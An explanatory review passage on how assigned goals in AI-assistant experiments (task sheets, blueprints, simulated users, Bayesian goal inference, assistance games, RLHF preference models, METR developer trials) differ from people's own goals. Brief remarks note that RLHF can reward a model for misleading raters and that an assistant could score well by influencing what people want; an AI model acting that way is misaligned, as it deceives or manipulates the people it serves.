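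The researchers also decided when a task was finished. In 31 of 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while a mistake remained. An analyst working alone would have kept the wrong answer, but here the researcher pointed out the mistake and the participants carried on, so only 7 attempts ended in failure.

### How much people copy

When participants write their own prompts and are free to paste, they often copy the task instructions. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake, and randomly assigned some of them to use a chatbot. The chatbot users copied 41% of their prompts directly from the instructions, yet they took 10 seconds longer on the easier tasks than people working without the chatbot. The time lost may differ for people with simple questions of their own, who have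 to word their prompts themselves but can skip the chatbot whenever it seems slower.

Learners do much the same with assigned exercises. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* classifies about 1,670 prompts that beginners wrote while learning to program.

| How the prompt related to the exercise | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Copied all or part of it | 52% |
| Reworded it accurately, with every detail | 20% |
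| Left out details or was vague | 13% |
| Misinterpreted it | 2% |
| Unrelated to it | 4% |

The remaining prompts fall outside the main groups in *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (2023). The 13% matter disproportionately because the vague prompts often produced code that omitted something or behaved in unintended ways. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that a lower share of prompts, 32%, were identical to the whole exercise. Much of the difference comes from whether partial copies are counted.

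*Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025) found that students in one session of a graduate robotics course typed an average of 71 characters per prompt and pasted 457. Some of the pasted text may have been their own code or error messages, which they would also paste when working on their own projects, so the amount pasted doesn't show how much they copied from the assigned goal.

### What everyday requests leave out

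*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a prompt in which a student asks for a cover letter for a tutoring job and pastes in their past experience. The researchers point out that such prompts are long because of the pasted material, not because the student has explained much. The prompt includes the student's experience planning lessons, but not who the employer is or why the student wants the job. A participant who pastes in a task sheet, by contrast, has usually given the assistant the entire goal.

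*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* makes a more systematic comparison, using 600 everyday conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and a chatbot. Each conversation came with a description of the user's problem, drawn from the conversation. The researchers gave this description to a language model and had it play the user. In effect, they turned one person's own goal into a task sheet for a machine.

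The simulated conversations looked very different from the originals. A classifier trained to tell real users from simulated ones gave real users an average probability of 0.99 of being human and simulated users 0.07. The researchers also scored how closely users matched the human average in how they disclosed information, such as how early they gave identifying details. Simulated users scored 62.9% and samples of real users 92.9%. The score doesn't show whether the simulated users disclosed too much or too little.

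None of these studies measures how often everyday requests leave out something the assistant needs. Prompt length is an unreliable guide, because a long prompt can still be incomplete, while someone who only wants to know when a shop closes may need to write very little. Researchers could get a better estimate by asking people, just after they send a prompt, what else they would want the assistant to know. This could still miss details that people think of only later, as the gift buyer might not think of the old watch until a list of new ones appeared.

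### Users who have only a task sheet

Simulated users, such as the language model that played the patient in Bean and colleagues' study, are the extreme case of an assigned goal. For a simulated gift buyer, details such as a father and an old watch exist only if someone writes them into the instructions.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators made the assistant look better than it did with people. These simulators tended to give complete information early and seldom showed real frustration. One based on GPT-4o kept its turns short only 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people, and was polite about three times as often as they were.

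But the people in this study were also playing a role, using the same instructions as the model. The comparison shows how a language model and a person differ when they use a task sheet, but it doesn't show how either differs from a customer with a real parcel to return. That customer may have to look for the order number or not know which of two problems to mention first. The assistant's success rate with real customers could therefore be lower than 63.6%, although real customers may also try harder to get their money back.

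Simulators don't make every task easier. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) grouped shopping tasks by how often an assistant succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. On tasks where it had succeeded three times, it succeeded with only 39.0% of US participants, but on tasks where it had failed every time, it succeeded with 30.8%. Part of this second gap is probably an artefact, because five failures in a row are often partly bad luck, and the assistant would do better if the simulation were run again. There were also only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

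The same study shows that a task sheet doesn't make people's requests uniform. Seshadri and colleagues drew everyone's tasks from the same pool, but the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and it would not show up in tests with a simulator that writes in one style.

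### Making simulated users more difficult

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tries to correct simulated users' excessive cooperation by adding personas, which are instructions that make the users terse, distracted or suspicious. The researchers repeatedly refine the program that writes the personas by comparing the resulting conversations with real ones. In a blind test, 16 people judged simulated users with personas to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for human participants and 46.5% for the default simulator.

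A simulated user can sound more human while disclosing information less as people do. On the WildChat conversations, the personas raised the classifier's estimated probability that the user was human from 0.07 to 0.99, but the match on information disclosure fell from 62.9% to 56.4%. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

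The personas also don't change the goal. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zip, and some personas have instructions to "forget" the zip at first. The zip is still part of the goal, so an assistant that asks enough questions will recover it. The gift buyer, by contrast, is vague because they haven't decided what to buy. An assistant trained on customers who hold back details may learn to extract them, but it gets little practice at helping someone decide what they want.

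The researchers tested whether the training helped with people in 239 live chats. An assistant trained partly on persona-driven conversations succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for one trained only on the default simulator. A gap of 7 percentage points between two groups of about 120 chats could easily arise by chance, though an analysis that compared the assistants within each task favoured the persona-driven training more strongly.

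For these live chats, the researchers had to rewrite the simulator's tasks for people. They removed the instructions about how to behave, gave each participant a short briefing with numbered aims, and held back the details until they were needed. When the assistant asked for a postcode, for example, a card appeared with the postcode on it. A second card suggested a more resistant response, such as asking why the assistant needed it. Participants then replied in their own words.

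This design improves on an ordinary task sheet because it prevents people from pasting every detail into their first message. But the cards also suggest when to hesitate or push back, so the researchers can't tell how much of that behavior came from the participants. Participants also had no say in when to stop, because a language model signalled when they had dealt with every aim.

### Pictures in place of text

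Experimenters who mainly want natural wording can replace the written task with pictures. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) asked crowd workers to describe restaurants from either a list of attributes or a set of icons. Someone who reads "child-friendly[yes]" tends to write "It is child-friendly", while someone who sees an icon of a child may write "good for kids". The order of a list can also influence people, so *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) shuffled its attribute lists and placed its icons on a map.

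Pictures can also make people work out part of the task. In *Promptly* (2023), researchers showed 36 graduate students a picture of an example input and the desired output, and asked them to get ChatGPT to write a program that would turn one into the other. The students couldn't paste the problem, and they had to identify the rule before they could describe it.

The drawback is that people may interpret the same picture differently. *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (2017) cites earlier work in which drawings produced varied wording but not exactly the same meaning. A picture of a watch with a $200 price tag could mean "under $200" or "about $200", and if the watch has a leather strap, some participants will ask for leather. The experimenter then has to decide whether a steel watch counts as a failure. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* also notes that pictures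 can express only limited complexity. It would be hard, for example, to draw a father who is fond of his old watch.

An experimenter who shows participants a picture of a watch also chooses the present for them, just as the maps in the Pittsburgh bus study gave every caller the goal of finding a route. The experimenter could instead show a drawing of a man with hiking boots and a cake with 60 candles, and let participants choose the present. They would then have to find their own words, set their own budget and decide when to stop. But the experimenter would no longer have a correct answer to score against, and participants still wouldn't know the man.

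## Tests of whether an assistant can infer a person's goal

To test how well an assistant can infer a person's goal from their behaviour, researchers need a correct answer to compare its guesses with. They usually choose the goal themselves, show it to the participant and hide it from the assistant. This lets them mark each guess right or wrong, but the goals they choose tend to be easier to guess than people's own goals.

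### From actions to goals

The standard method starts from a list of candidate goals. Each goal *g* has a prior probability, P(g), which is how likely it is before the person has done anything. Each action *a*, such as a click, a message or the placing of a block, has a likelihood, P(a | g), which is how probable that action is for someone with that goal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) ÷ Σ P(a | g′) × P(g′)

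The sum covers every goal g′ on the list, so the resulting probabilities add up to 1. After the next action, the assistant applies the rule again, using the latest probabilities as its priors.

A person's legibility after *n* actions is defined as P(g\* | a₁, …, aₙ), the probability that the observer then gives to the person's true goal, g\*. It depends on the observer's list of possible goals, priors and likelihoods as well as on the person's behaviour, so the same person can be legible to one assistant and not to another.

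Researchers often get the likelihoods by treating people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(a | g) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, g))

Here Q(a, g) is the value of the action to someone with that goal, including whatever it makes possible later. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the assistant divides each result by the total to get probabilities. The number β sets how strongly people favour better actions. A person with β near 0 picks at random, while a person with a very large β picks only the best actions (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*). If there are two actions and one is worth one point more, people choose it 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

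A low value of β, which researchers call a rationality parameter, may mean only that someone is new to the interface or doesn't care which option they take. Someone paid a flat fee to find a watch under $200 would probably have a high β for the price, which is on the task sheet, and a low β for the strap, which isn't.

### Two goals and two actions

Suppose a shopping assistant considers only two goals, a watch for the father or hiking gear, and gives each a prior of 50%. The participant with the task sheet types "men's watches under $200" and then opens a listing. Say that each action has a likelihood of 0.9 if the person wants a watch and 0.2 if they want hiking gear, since a hiker's family might look at watches with a compass. If the two actions are independent once the goal is fixed, the assistant can multiply their likelihoods:

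- Watch: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405
- Hiking gear: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.020
- Confidence in the watch: 0.405 ÷ (0.405 + 0.020) = 95%

The gift buyer at home types "presents for dad" and opens an article about outdoor watches. These actions fit both goals. If their likelihood is 0.6 for a watch and 0.4 for hiking gear, the same calculation puts the probability of a watch at 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. It would take eight clues of this quality for the assistant's confidence to pass 95%.

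These likelihoods are invented, but they show why a high score for goal inference may depend a lot on the task sheet. The assistant used the same rule both times, and only the clues differed.

A second problem arises if developers estimate the likelihoods from participants with task sheets and then release the assistant to the public. Ordinary shoppers might type "men's watches under $200" and open a listing for many reasons, so that the true likelihoods for them are 0.6 and 0.4. After seeing these two actions, the assistant would still report 95% confidence but would be right only 69% of the time.

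### When the real goal isn't on the list

Suppose instead that the buyer wants a new strap for the father's old watch, a goal that isn't on the list. The buyer types "men's watches under $200" and opens a listing to see what kind of strap would suit the old watch. These are the same two actions as before, so the assistant is again 95% confident that the buyer wants a new watch. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so the most plausible wrong goal gets most of it. An unlisted goal has a prior of zero, so the buyer's legibility stays at zero whatever they do.

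Sometimes the assistant could notice that something is wrong. If the buyer searched for "20 mm leather strap" and then for a guide to fitting one, each search might have a likelihood of 0.09 for someone who wants a watch and 0.02 for someone who wants hiking gear. The ratio is the same as before, so the assistant would still be 95% confident that the buyer wants a watch. But the two actions together have a probability of only about 0.4% under the assistant's model, compared with 42.5% for the participant's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if it saw actions that were very unlikely under every goal. This safeguard doesn't help when the buyer behaves just like someone shopping for a watch.

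Experiments with assigned goals rarely test whether an assistant can infer a goal missing from its list of possible goals, because the experimenter normally picks the goal from that list. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that infers goals from both actions and instructions. In one of the two simulated settings, the person wants one of four coloured gems. In the other, they want one of 6 to 12 household tasks done, such as setting a table. The assistant starts by treating every goal as equally likely and can check each one in turn.

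Within these limits, the assistant can infer a good deal that the person doesn't say. If the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant has to infer how many of each to bring. Tan and colleagues report that their assistant did much better than GPT-4V, a leading model of the time, and better than a system that took instructions literally. Its inferences also closely matched those of human raters.

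Their assistant updates its probabilities about the person's goal based only on what the person does. Otherwise, an assistant that has done nothing so far might treat its own inaction as evidence and conclude that the goal requires no help.

### A listed goal the assistant can't recognise

A person may be unable to convey a goal even when it is on the robot's list of possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain. The person wants a shape that needs both remaining blocks at the side. The robot assigns this goal a prior of 25% and treats a shape with one block at the side and one on top as the probable goal.

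The person's clearest signal is to put a block at the side. Someone with the true goal would always do this, while someone who wanted the other shape would do it half the time, because they could place their two blocks in either order. The robot's confidence in the true goal rises only to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and completes the same wrong shape. The person can't prevent this whenever the robot's prior for the true goal is below a third.

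The robot fails because it assumes that people act as if they were alone. In the proposed solution, it assumes that people choose their actions partly to show it what they want. A block at the side then becomes a clear signal, and the robot's confidence in the true goal approaches 100%.

This result is theoretical, and experiments need to test whether people behave this way. Participants may do so more than ordinary users if experimenters tell them that the assistant can't see their goal, because they then know what information it lacks. The gift buyer may not know what the assistant has already assumed.

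### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on that goal. The best assistant earns the highest expected total reward with that person across the goals the person might have.

In this model, the assistant asks a question when doing so raises its expected score. Suppose it earns 1 point for the right present, loses 1 point for the wrong one, and loses 0.2 points for asking a question that settles the matter. Asking then always earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points. If the assistant is 95% confident that a watch is the right present, it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points from buying one immediately, so it should buy the watch. If it is 69% confident, it can expect only 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 points, so it should ask. An assistant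 that follows this rule perfectly might therefore never ask a question in a study with clear task sheets, and researchers wouldn't find out whether its questions were any good.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Raters can be fooled, so RLHF can reward a model for misleading them. It also gives a model little reason to ask what someone means, because raters usually judge one response at a time. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal rather than their opinion of the latest response.

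The calculations quickly become unmanageable. Earlier researchers had mostly studied small grids with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a range of goals closer to what people bring to an assistant, so they used Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks.

### Building from a blueprint

In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the game, the building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees the target house, but the assistant doesn't. The researchers measure progress by the distance to the target, which is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to finish the house. The reward for an action is how much it reduces this distance, so placing a correct block earns 1 point and placing an incorrect one loses 1 point.

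A common trial-and-error training method failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179.

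To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of how people build. They recorded five people over 18 sessions as they built from a transparent blueprint laid over the game, then compared several models with the recordings. One model, which approximated the noisily rational formula, predicted people's actions very poorly. It also finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. The best models combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

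The formula therefore described people badly even when they had a precise goal in front of them. The better models learned from people who also had a precise goal, and who were told in half their sessions to build quickly and efficiently. An assistant trained with these models learns what someone is likely to do next when they already know where every block goes. If someone designing a house as they build puts up a wall just to see how it looks, the assistant would probably treat it as part of the plan.

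The researchers then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each had a different house to build and built it five times. They first built it alone for practice. They then built it once more alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with a baseline assistant, and once with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers had trained the baseline on simulated sessions to predict people's actions, then fine-tuned it on recordings of a human assistant. They didn't tell participants which assistant they had. Participants rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

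| Assistant | Mean helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the others. The human expert couldn't see the blueprint either, so the gap between 3.1 and 4.0 reflects how much more a skilled partner can do with the same information.

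These are good results for a hard problem. The assistant had never seen any of the target houses, and there were too many possibilities to check one by one. Participants also had no way to tell it what they wanted, so it had to infer the goal from their building alone.

### What the blueprint settles in advance

The blueprint specifies every block, so a participant never has to wonder whether the house should have another window. They can immediately see and correct the assistant's mistakes, so their corrections are reliable clues to the goal. A gift buyer's decision to skip past a suggested watch is harder to interpret, because the buyer may dislike the colour, may have just remembered the old watch, or may not know why they skipped it.

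The target houses also came from the same collection as the training houses. The researchers kept the two sets apart, so the test was fair, but training still gave the assistant sensible priors about what houses in this collection tend to look like. An assistant for the public has to estimate its priors from whatever evidence its developers have about users, and some users will want things the developers never thought of.

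Finally, the goal can't change after the game starts, and participants built the same house in all five rounds. Varying the order of the assistants evened out the effect of practice on the comparison, but participants still became familiar with the house, which they had already built four times before the last round.

The scoring depends on the goal staying fixed. Suppose someone plans a flat roof, sees the finished walls and decides on a pitched roof instead. One assistant detects the change and places 20 blocks for the pitched roof, none of which are in the original blueprint. Another places 20 blocks for the flat roof. The first assistant loses 20 points and the second gains 20 when they are scored against the original blueprint.

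The target houses in the AssistanceZero study came from a collection that other researchers had made by asking people to build any house they liked. Those builders could change their designs as they went, and some may well have done so, but the study's participants were copying the finished houses.

### Teaching people what to prefer

Reward learning, the part of RLHF in which an algorithm estimates what people value from their choices, raises a similar problem. The algorithm relies on an assumption about how people's values determine their choices. If that assumption is wrong, its estimates of their values will be wrong too.

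Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two such rules. They made a simple game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. A coin earns $1 and a roadblock costs $1. Participants learned these values through instructions and practice games, with the stated aim of making as much money as possible for the van. They then watched 40 to 50 pairs of short clips and said which clip in each pair they preferred.

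Under the first rule, people prefer the clip in which the van earns more. Under the second, they prefer the clip with less regret, which is how far the van's moves fall short of the best it could have done. These preferences can differ. If one van drives two squares towards the destination and another drives two squares away from it, each has spent $2, so people have no preference under the first rule. Under the regret rule, they prefer the clip of the van driving towards the destination.

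The regret rule predicted people's choices better than the earnings rule did. It gave the choices people made an average probability (geometric mean) of about 57%, compared with 54% for the earnings rule and 50% for guessing. When the algorithm had few choices to learn from, the regret rule also led more often to a van that drove nearly as well as possible.

Of the 143 people who took part, only 50 were included in the results. Knox and colleagues removed 58 for scoring too low on a test of whether they understood the game. They removed another 35, or 41% of those who had passed the test, for preferring at least once a clip in which the van hit a sheep over one in which it didn't. The researchers took such a choice as a sign of confusion or inattention, which is reasonable when everyone has just learned that hitting a sheep costs $50. But removing these people also selected for participants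 whose choices better fitted the values they had been taught. If participants had used their own values, researchers would have found it harder to tell a mistake from an unusual preference.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, went further and tried to make people's choices fit the algorithm's rule. They again taught everyone the game's values first. In one experiment, they then trained ten people to compare clips by earnings and ten to compare them by regret, while another ten received neither kind of training. Both kinds of training made choices fit the intended rule significantly better.

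After learning a rule in the delivery game, people made choices in a new game about a spaceship. Those trained on earnings still followed their rule more closely than the untrained group did, but those trained on regret didn't follow theirs any more closely. The researchers suspect that working out regret and then learning another game had tired them. The untrained group's choices also fitted the regret rule fairly well already, so there was less room to improve.

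Even the wording of the question can affect people's choices. In another experiment, with nine people per group, some participants saw "Which path do you prefer?" and others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording moved choices slightly but significantly towards the earnings rule. A third wording, which asked about better decision-making, had no significant effect on how well choices fitted the regret rule.

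### The case for a known target

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they taught people the game's values "to enable our analysis". This was necessary because they wanted to train people to express their values differently without changing the values themselves. Since everyone had learned the same values, they could check whether the algorithm recovered them more accurately after the training. If people had brought their own values, a change in their choices could have meant either that they were expressing the same values differently or that they now wanted something else.

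Knox and colleagues describe a common design in which researchers teach people a measure of success or pay them to pursue it, hide it from the algorithm, and then judge the algorithm by it. Researchers need to know the goal to check whether an assistant has inferred it correctly. Smith assigned preferences to his traders for a similar reason.

Assigning goals is easiest to defend when researchers are comparing methods. The baseline and AssistanceZero were tested with the same people and the same houses, so the blueprint didn't obviously favour either. Failures are also informative, because an assistant that can't infer a complete, fixed goal from someone who has the blueprint in view will probably do no better when the person is still making up the goal.

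Success is harder to interpret, because the assistant could still fail when a goal is vague or unlisted. Researchers could test some of these cases without giving up a known target. To test goals far from anything in training, they could ask people to build a boat with an assistant trained only on houses. To test whether the assistant notices a change of goal, they could replace the blueprint halfway through and score each block against the blueprint in use when it was placed. They could also leave parts of the blueprint blank and count how often the assistant fills them in without waiting for the person to decide.

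An assistant can allow for changes between known goals with a small addition to Bayes' rule. Suppose it is 95% confident that a person wants the watch, and there is a 10% chance that the person switches between the watch and hiking gear before their next action. Its confidence should fall to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, before it sees that action. This keeps it from becoming so certain that it ignores a change of mind.

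### Aims that form during the work

A replacement blueprint still gives the participant a new goal from outside, but people also form their own goals as they work. The jacket buyer who realises that they want a short one has formed a new goal rather than switched between two existing ones. At the start, they had no true goal g\* about length, so no estimate of its probability could have been right or wrong. The best the assistant could have done was to avoid assuming a length too soon, perhaps by showing jackets of different lengths.

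Researchers can't assign an aim of this kind. They can tell a participant to change the roof, but not to discover that they would like a different one. Researchers could instead let participants design their own houses and ask them every few minutes what they intend to build. They could then compare the assistant's guesses with the answers given at each point, including "I haven't decided". However, the question might prompt participants to decide earlier than they otherwise would.

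Another test could count how many of the assistant's blocks remain when the person says the house is finished. This needs no blueprint, and it gives credit to an assistant that follows a change of plan. But people may leave a block in place because removing it is too much trouble, or because they have come to like it. An assistant that builds quickly could therefore score well by influencing what people want.

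A yoked design would show how much it matters that participants work from a blueprint. One group could design their own houses with the assistant's help, and a second group could then copy those houses with the same assistant. The comparison would slightly favour the second group, because the assistant would have helped shape the houses they copied.

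## Experiments on tasks that participants bring themselves

Researchers can ask participants to bring their own tasks and still randomly assign which assistant they use, or whether they may use one. Some of the best-known trials of this kind involve software developers, who usually have a list of work waiting. The tasks in these trials are real, but the developers choose which ones to share with the researchers.

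### One web server for 95 programmers

An earlier experiment gave every programmer the same task. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In May and June 2022, they hired 95 freelancers through Upwork and asked them to write a small web server in JavaScript. They gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random, and let the other 50 use anything else, including web searches.

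The instructions described a "toy" server and listed the code it should return for each kind of error. The task was complete when the program passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could see but not change. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $20 for taking more than 150.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a 56% reduction. The 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, so the size of the benefit was quite uncertain even for this one task.

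Everyone wrote the same program, so the researchers could compare completion times directly. But the assigned goal was also unusually easy for Copilot to pick up, because the researchers had put the instructions in the same file where participants would write their code. Copilot bases its suggestions on the surrounding text, so the whole goal was probably available to it before the participant typed anything. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may differ for other tasks, and that they didn't examine the quality of the code.

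### Developers' own work

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects supplied their own tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

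Fixing the list of tasks in advance kept the two sets of tasks comparable. If developers had chosen a task after learning that they could use AI, they might have picked one that suited it.

The developers completed 246 tasks, and the tasks where they could use AI took 19% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%.

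Developers working on their own projects also reported a weakness that the web server task could hardly have revealed, because the server had no history. They said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it. The developers had this knowledge but might not think to mention it.

Trials like this are expensive. The developers worked for about 490 hours at $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 in total, while Peng and colleagues could have paid their 95 freelancers at most about $15,000. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that studies of developers' own work are more ecologically valid but smaller, citing METR's trial and another with 19 participants.

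### What else changed besides the goal

The two experiments differed in who chose the tasks and in almost every other respect, so their results aren't enough to conclude that AI helps people with assigned tasks and hinders them with their own.

| | Copilot experiment | METR's first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2022 | 2025 |
| Source of the task | Researchers | Developers |
| Existing code | A short skeleton | Over a million lines on average |
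| Experience with the project | None | Five years on average |
| Main AI tools | Copilot | Cursor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Pay | More for finishing sooner | The same for every hour |
| What the researchers randomised | People | Tasks |
| Source of the times | Automatic records | Developers' own reports |
| End of the task | 12 tests passed | Developer satisfied, then any changes a reviewer wanted |

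Familiarity with the work probably explains some of the gap. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they already knew well. The developers supplied all the tasks themselves, so the source of the goal can't explain that pattern. Project size may also matter, because developers said AI performed worse in large, complex codebases.

Pay could have contributed too. A freelancer lost money by working slowly, but a developer on an hourly rate could use AI to make a task less tiring instead of quicker. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this affected how long the tasks took.

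Other studies of ordinary work have found benefits. Becker and colleagues list three in which AI raised developers' output by 26% to 55%. They object that these studies counted things like lines of code, which can increase without more useful work getting done. Even so, we can't assume that an assistant will do badly just because people are using it for their own tasks.

A broader comparison shows a similar gap between the laboratory and ordinary work. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 productivity studies published up to 2025. AI raised productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory result differed significantly from zero. Maier and colleagues note that laboratory tasks are usually shorter and more structured,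 and require less knowledge of existing code. Experimenters tend to write tasks like these, but the gap might be much smaller if they assigned long, messy tasks in old projects.

### The tasks that developers kept back

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers supplied over 800 tasks, and the researchers again decided at random when they could use AI. But the researchers came to regard the results as unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI (Becker, Rush et al., *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

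| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer estimates are compatible with no effect. METR (2026) still thinks, based partly on conversations with developers, that AI was likely helping them more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

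Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do about half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

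A small example shows what withholding does to the result. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40:

- All tasks submitted: (60 × 10% + 40 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 26%
- Half of the 40 withheld: (60 × 10% + 20 × 50%) ÷ 80 = 20%
- All of the 40 withheld: (60 × 10%) ÷ 60 = 10%

Randomisation can't correct this selection effect, because it happens only after the developers have submitted their tasks. In the middle case, the 20% result is correct for the 80 tasks in the trial, so the trial has internal validity, but the result doesn't hold for the developers' work as a whole.

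Results can also be biased when developers abandon tasks they submitted. METR found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose half of all tasks take 2 hours with or without AI, while the rest take 20 hours without it and 2 with it. If developers finish everything, the average is 11 hours without AI and 2 with it. If they abandon all the 20-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI drops to 2 hours and the benefit seems to vanish. This weakens internal validity because the finished tasks in the two conditions are no longer alike. Researchers can reduce the bias by adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take.

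METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. That follows only if developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up, and in the first trial they were wrong even about whether AI helped them on average. A reanalysis of the second trial suggests that their predictions are somewhat informative. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimates that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to speed up substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks.

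If the withheld tasks were like those, the bias would be modest. Even if developers had withheld as many tasks as they submitted, and AI saved 12% on each withheld task, the overall saving would be only about 9%. But developers were probably most reluctant to submit extreme tasks, such as one that takes 2 hours or 20, and the trial has little data on those.

### AI changes what people bring

People's own tasks also change once they have an AI. METR (2026) illustrated this in May with an engineer who has eight hours and spends them on four documents and four changes to a program, taking an hour over each. AI then halves the time for a program change but makes no difference to the documents. There are at least three ways to calculate the engineer's gain:

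- **On the old tasks:** The original day's work now takes 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 8 ÷ 6 − 1, or 33%.
- **On the new tasks:** The engineer now produces four documents and eight program changes in a day. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain is 12 ÷ 8 − 1, or 50%.
- **In value:** The gain lies somewhere in between. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

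The ordering depends on the engineer dividing the day sensibly and knowing how much AI helps with each task. When AI greatly reduces the time some work takes, the three figures move further apart. If a program change once took five hours and now takes one, the gains become 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value. METR calls work that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task".

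When researchers ask people to bring their own tasks, the results depend on whether people choose tasks they needed to do before they had an assistant or tasks they have started doing since. Someone buying a gift might ask a chatbot to compare 40 watches, which they would never have done by hand. The chatbot saves them hours over doing the comparison themselves, but they may not choose a better present.

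### Going back to a fixed task

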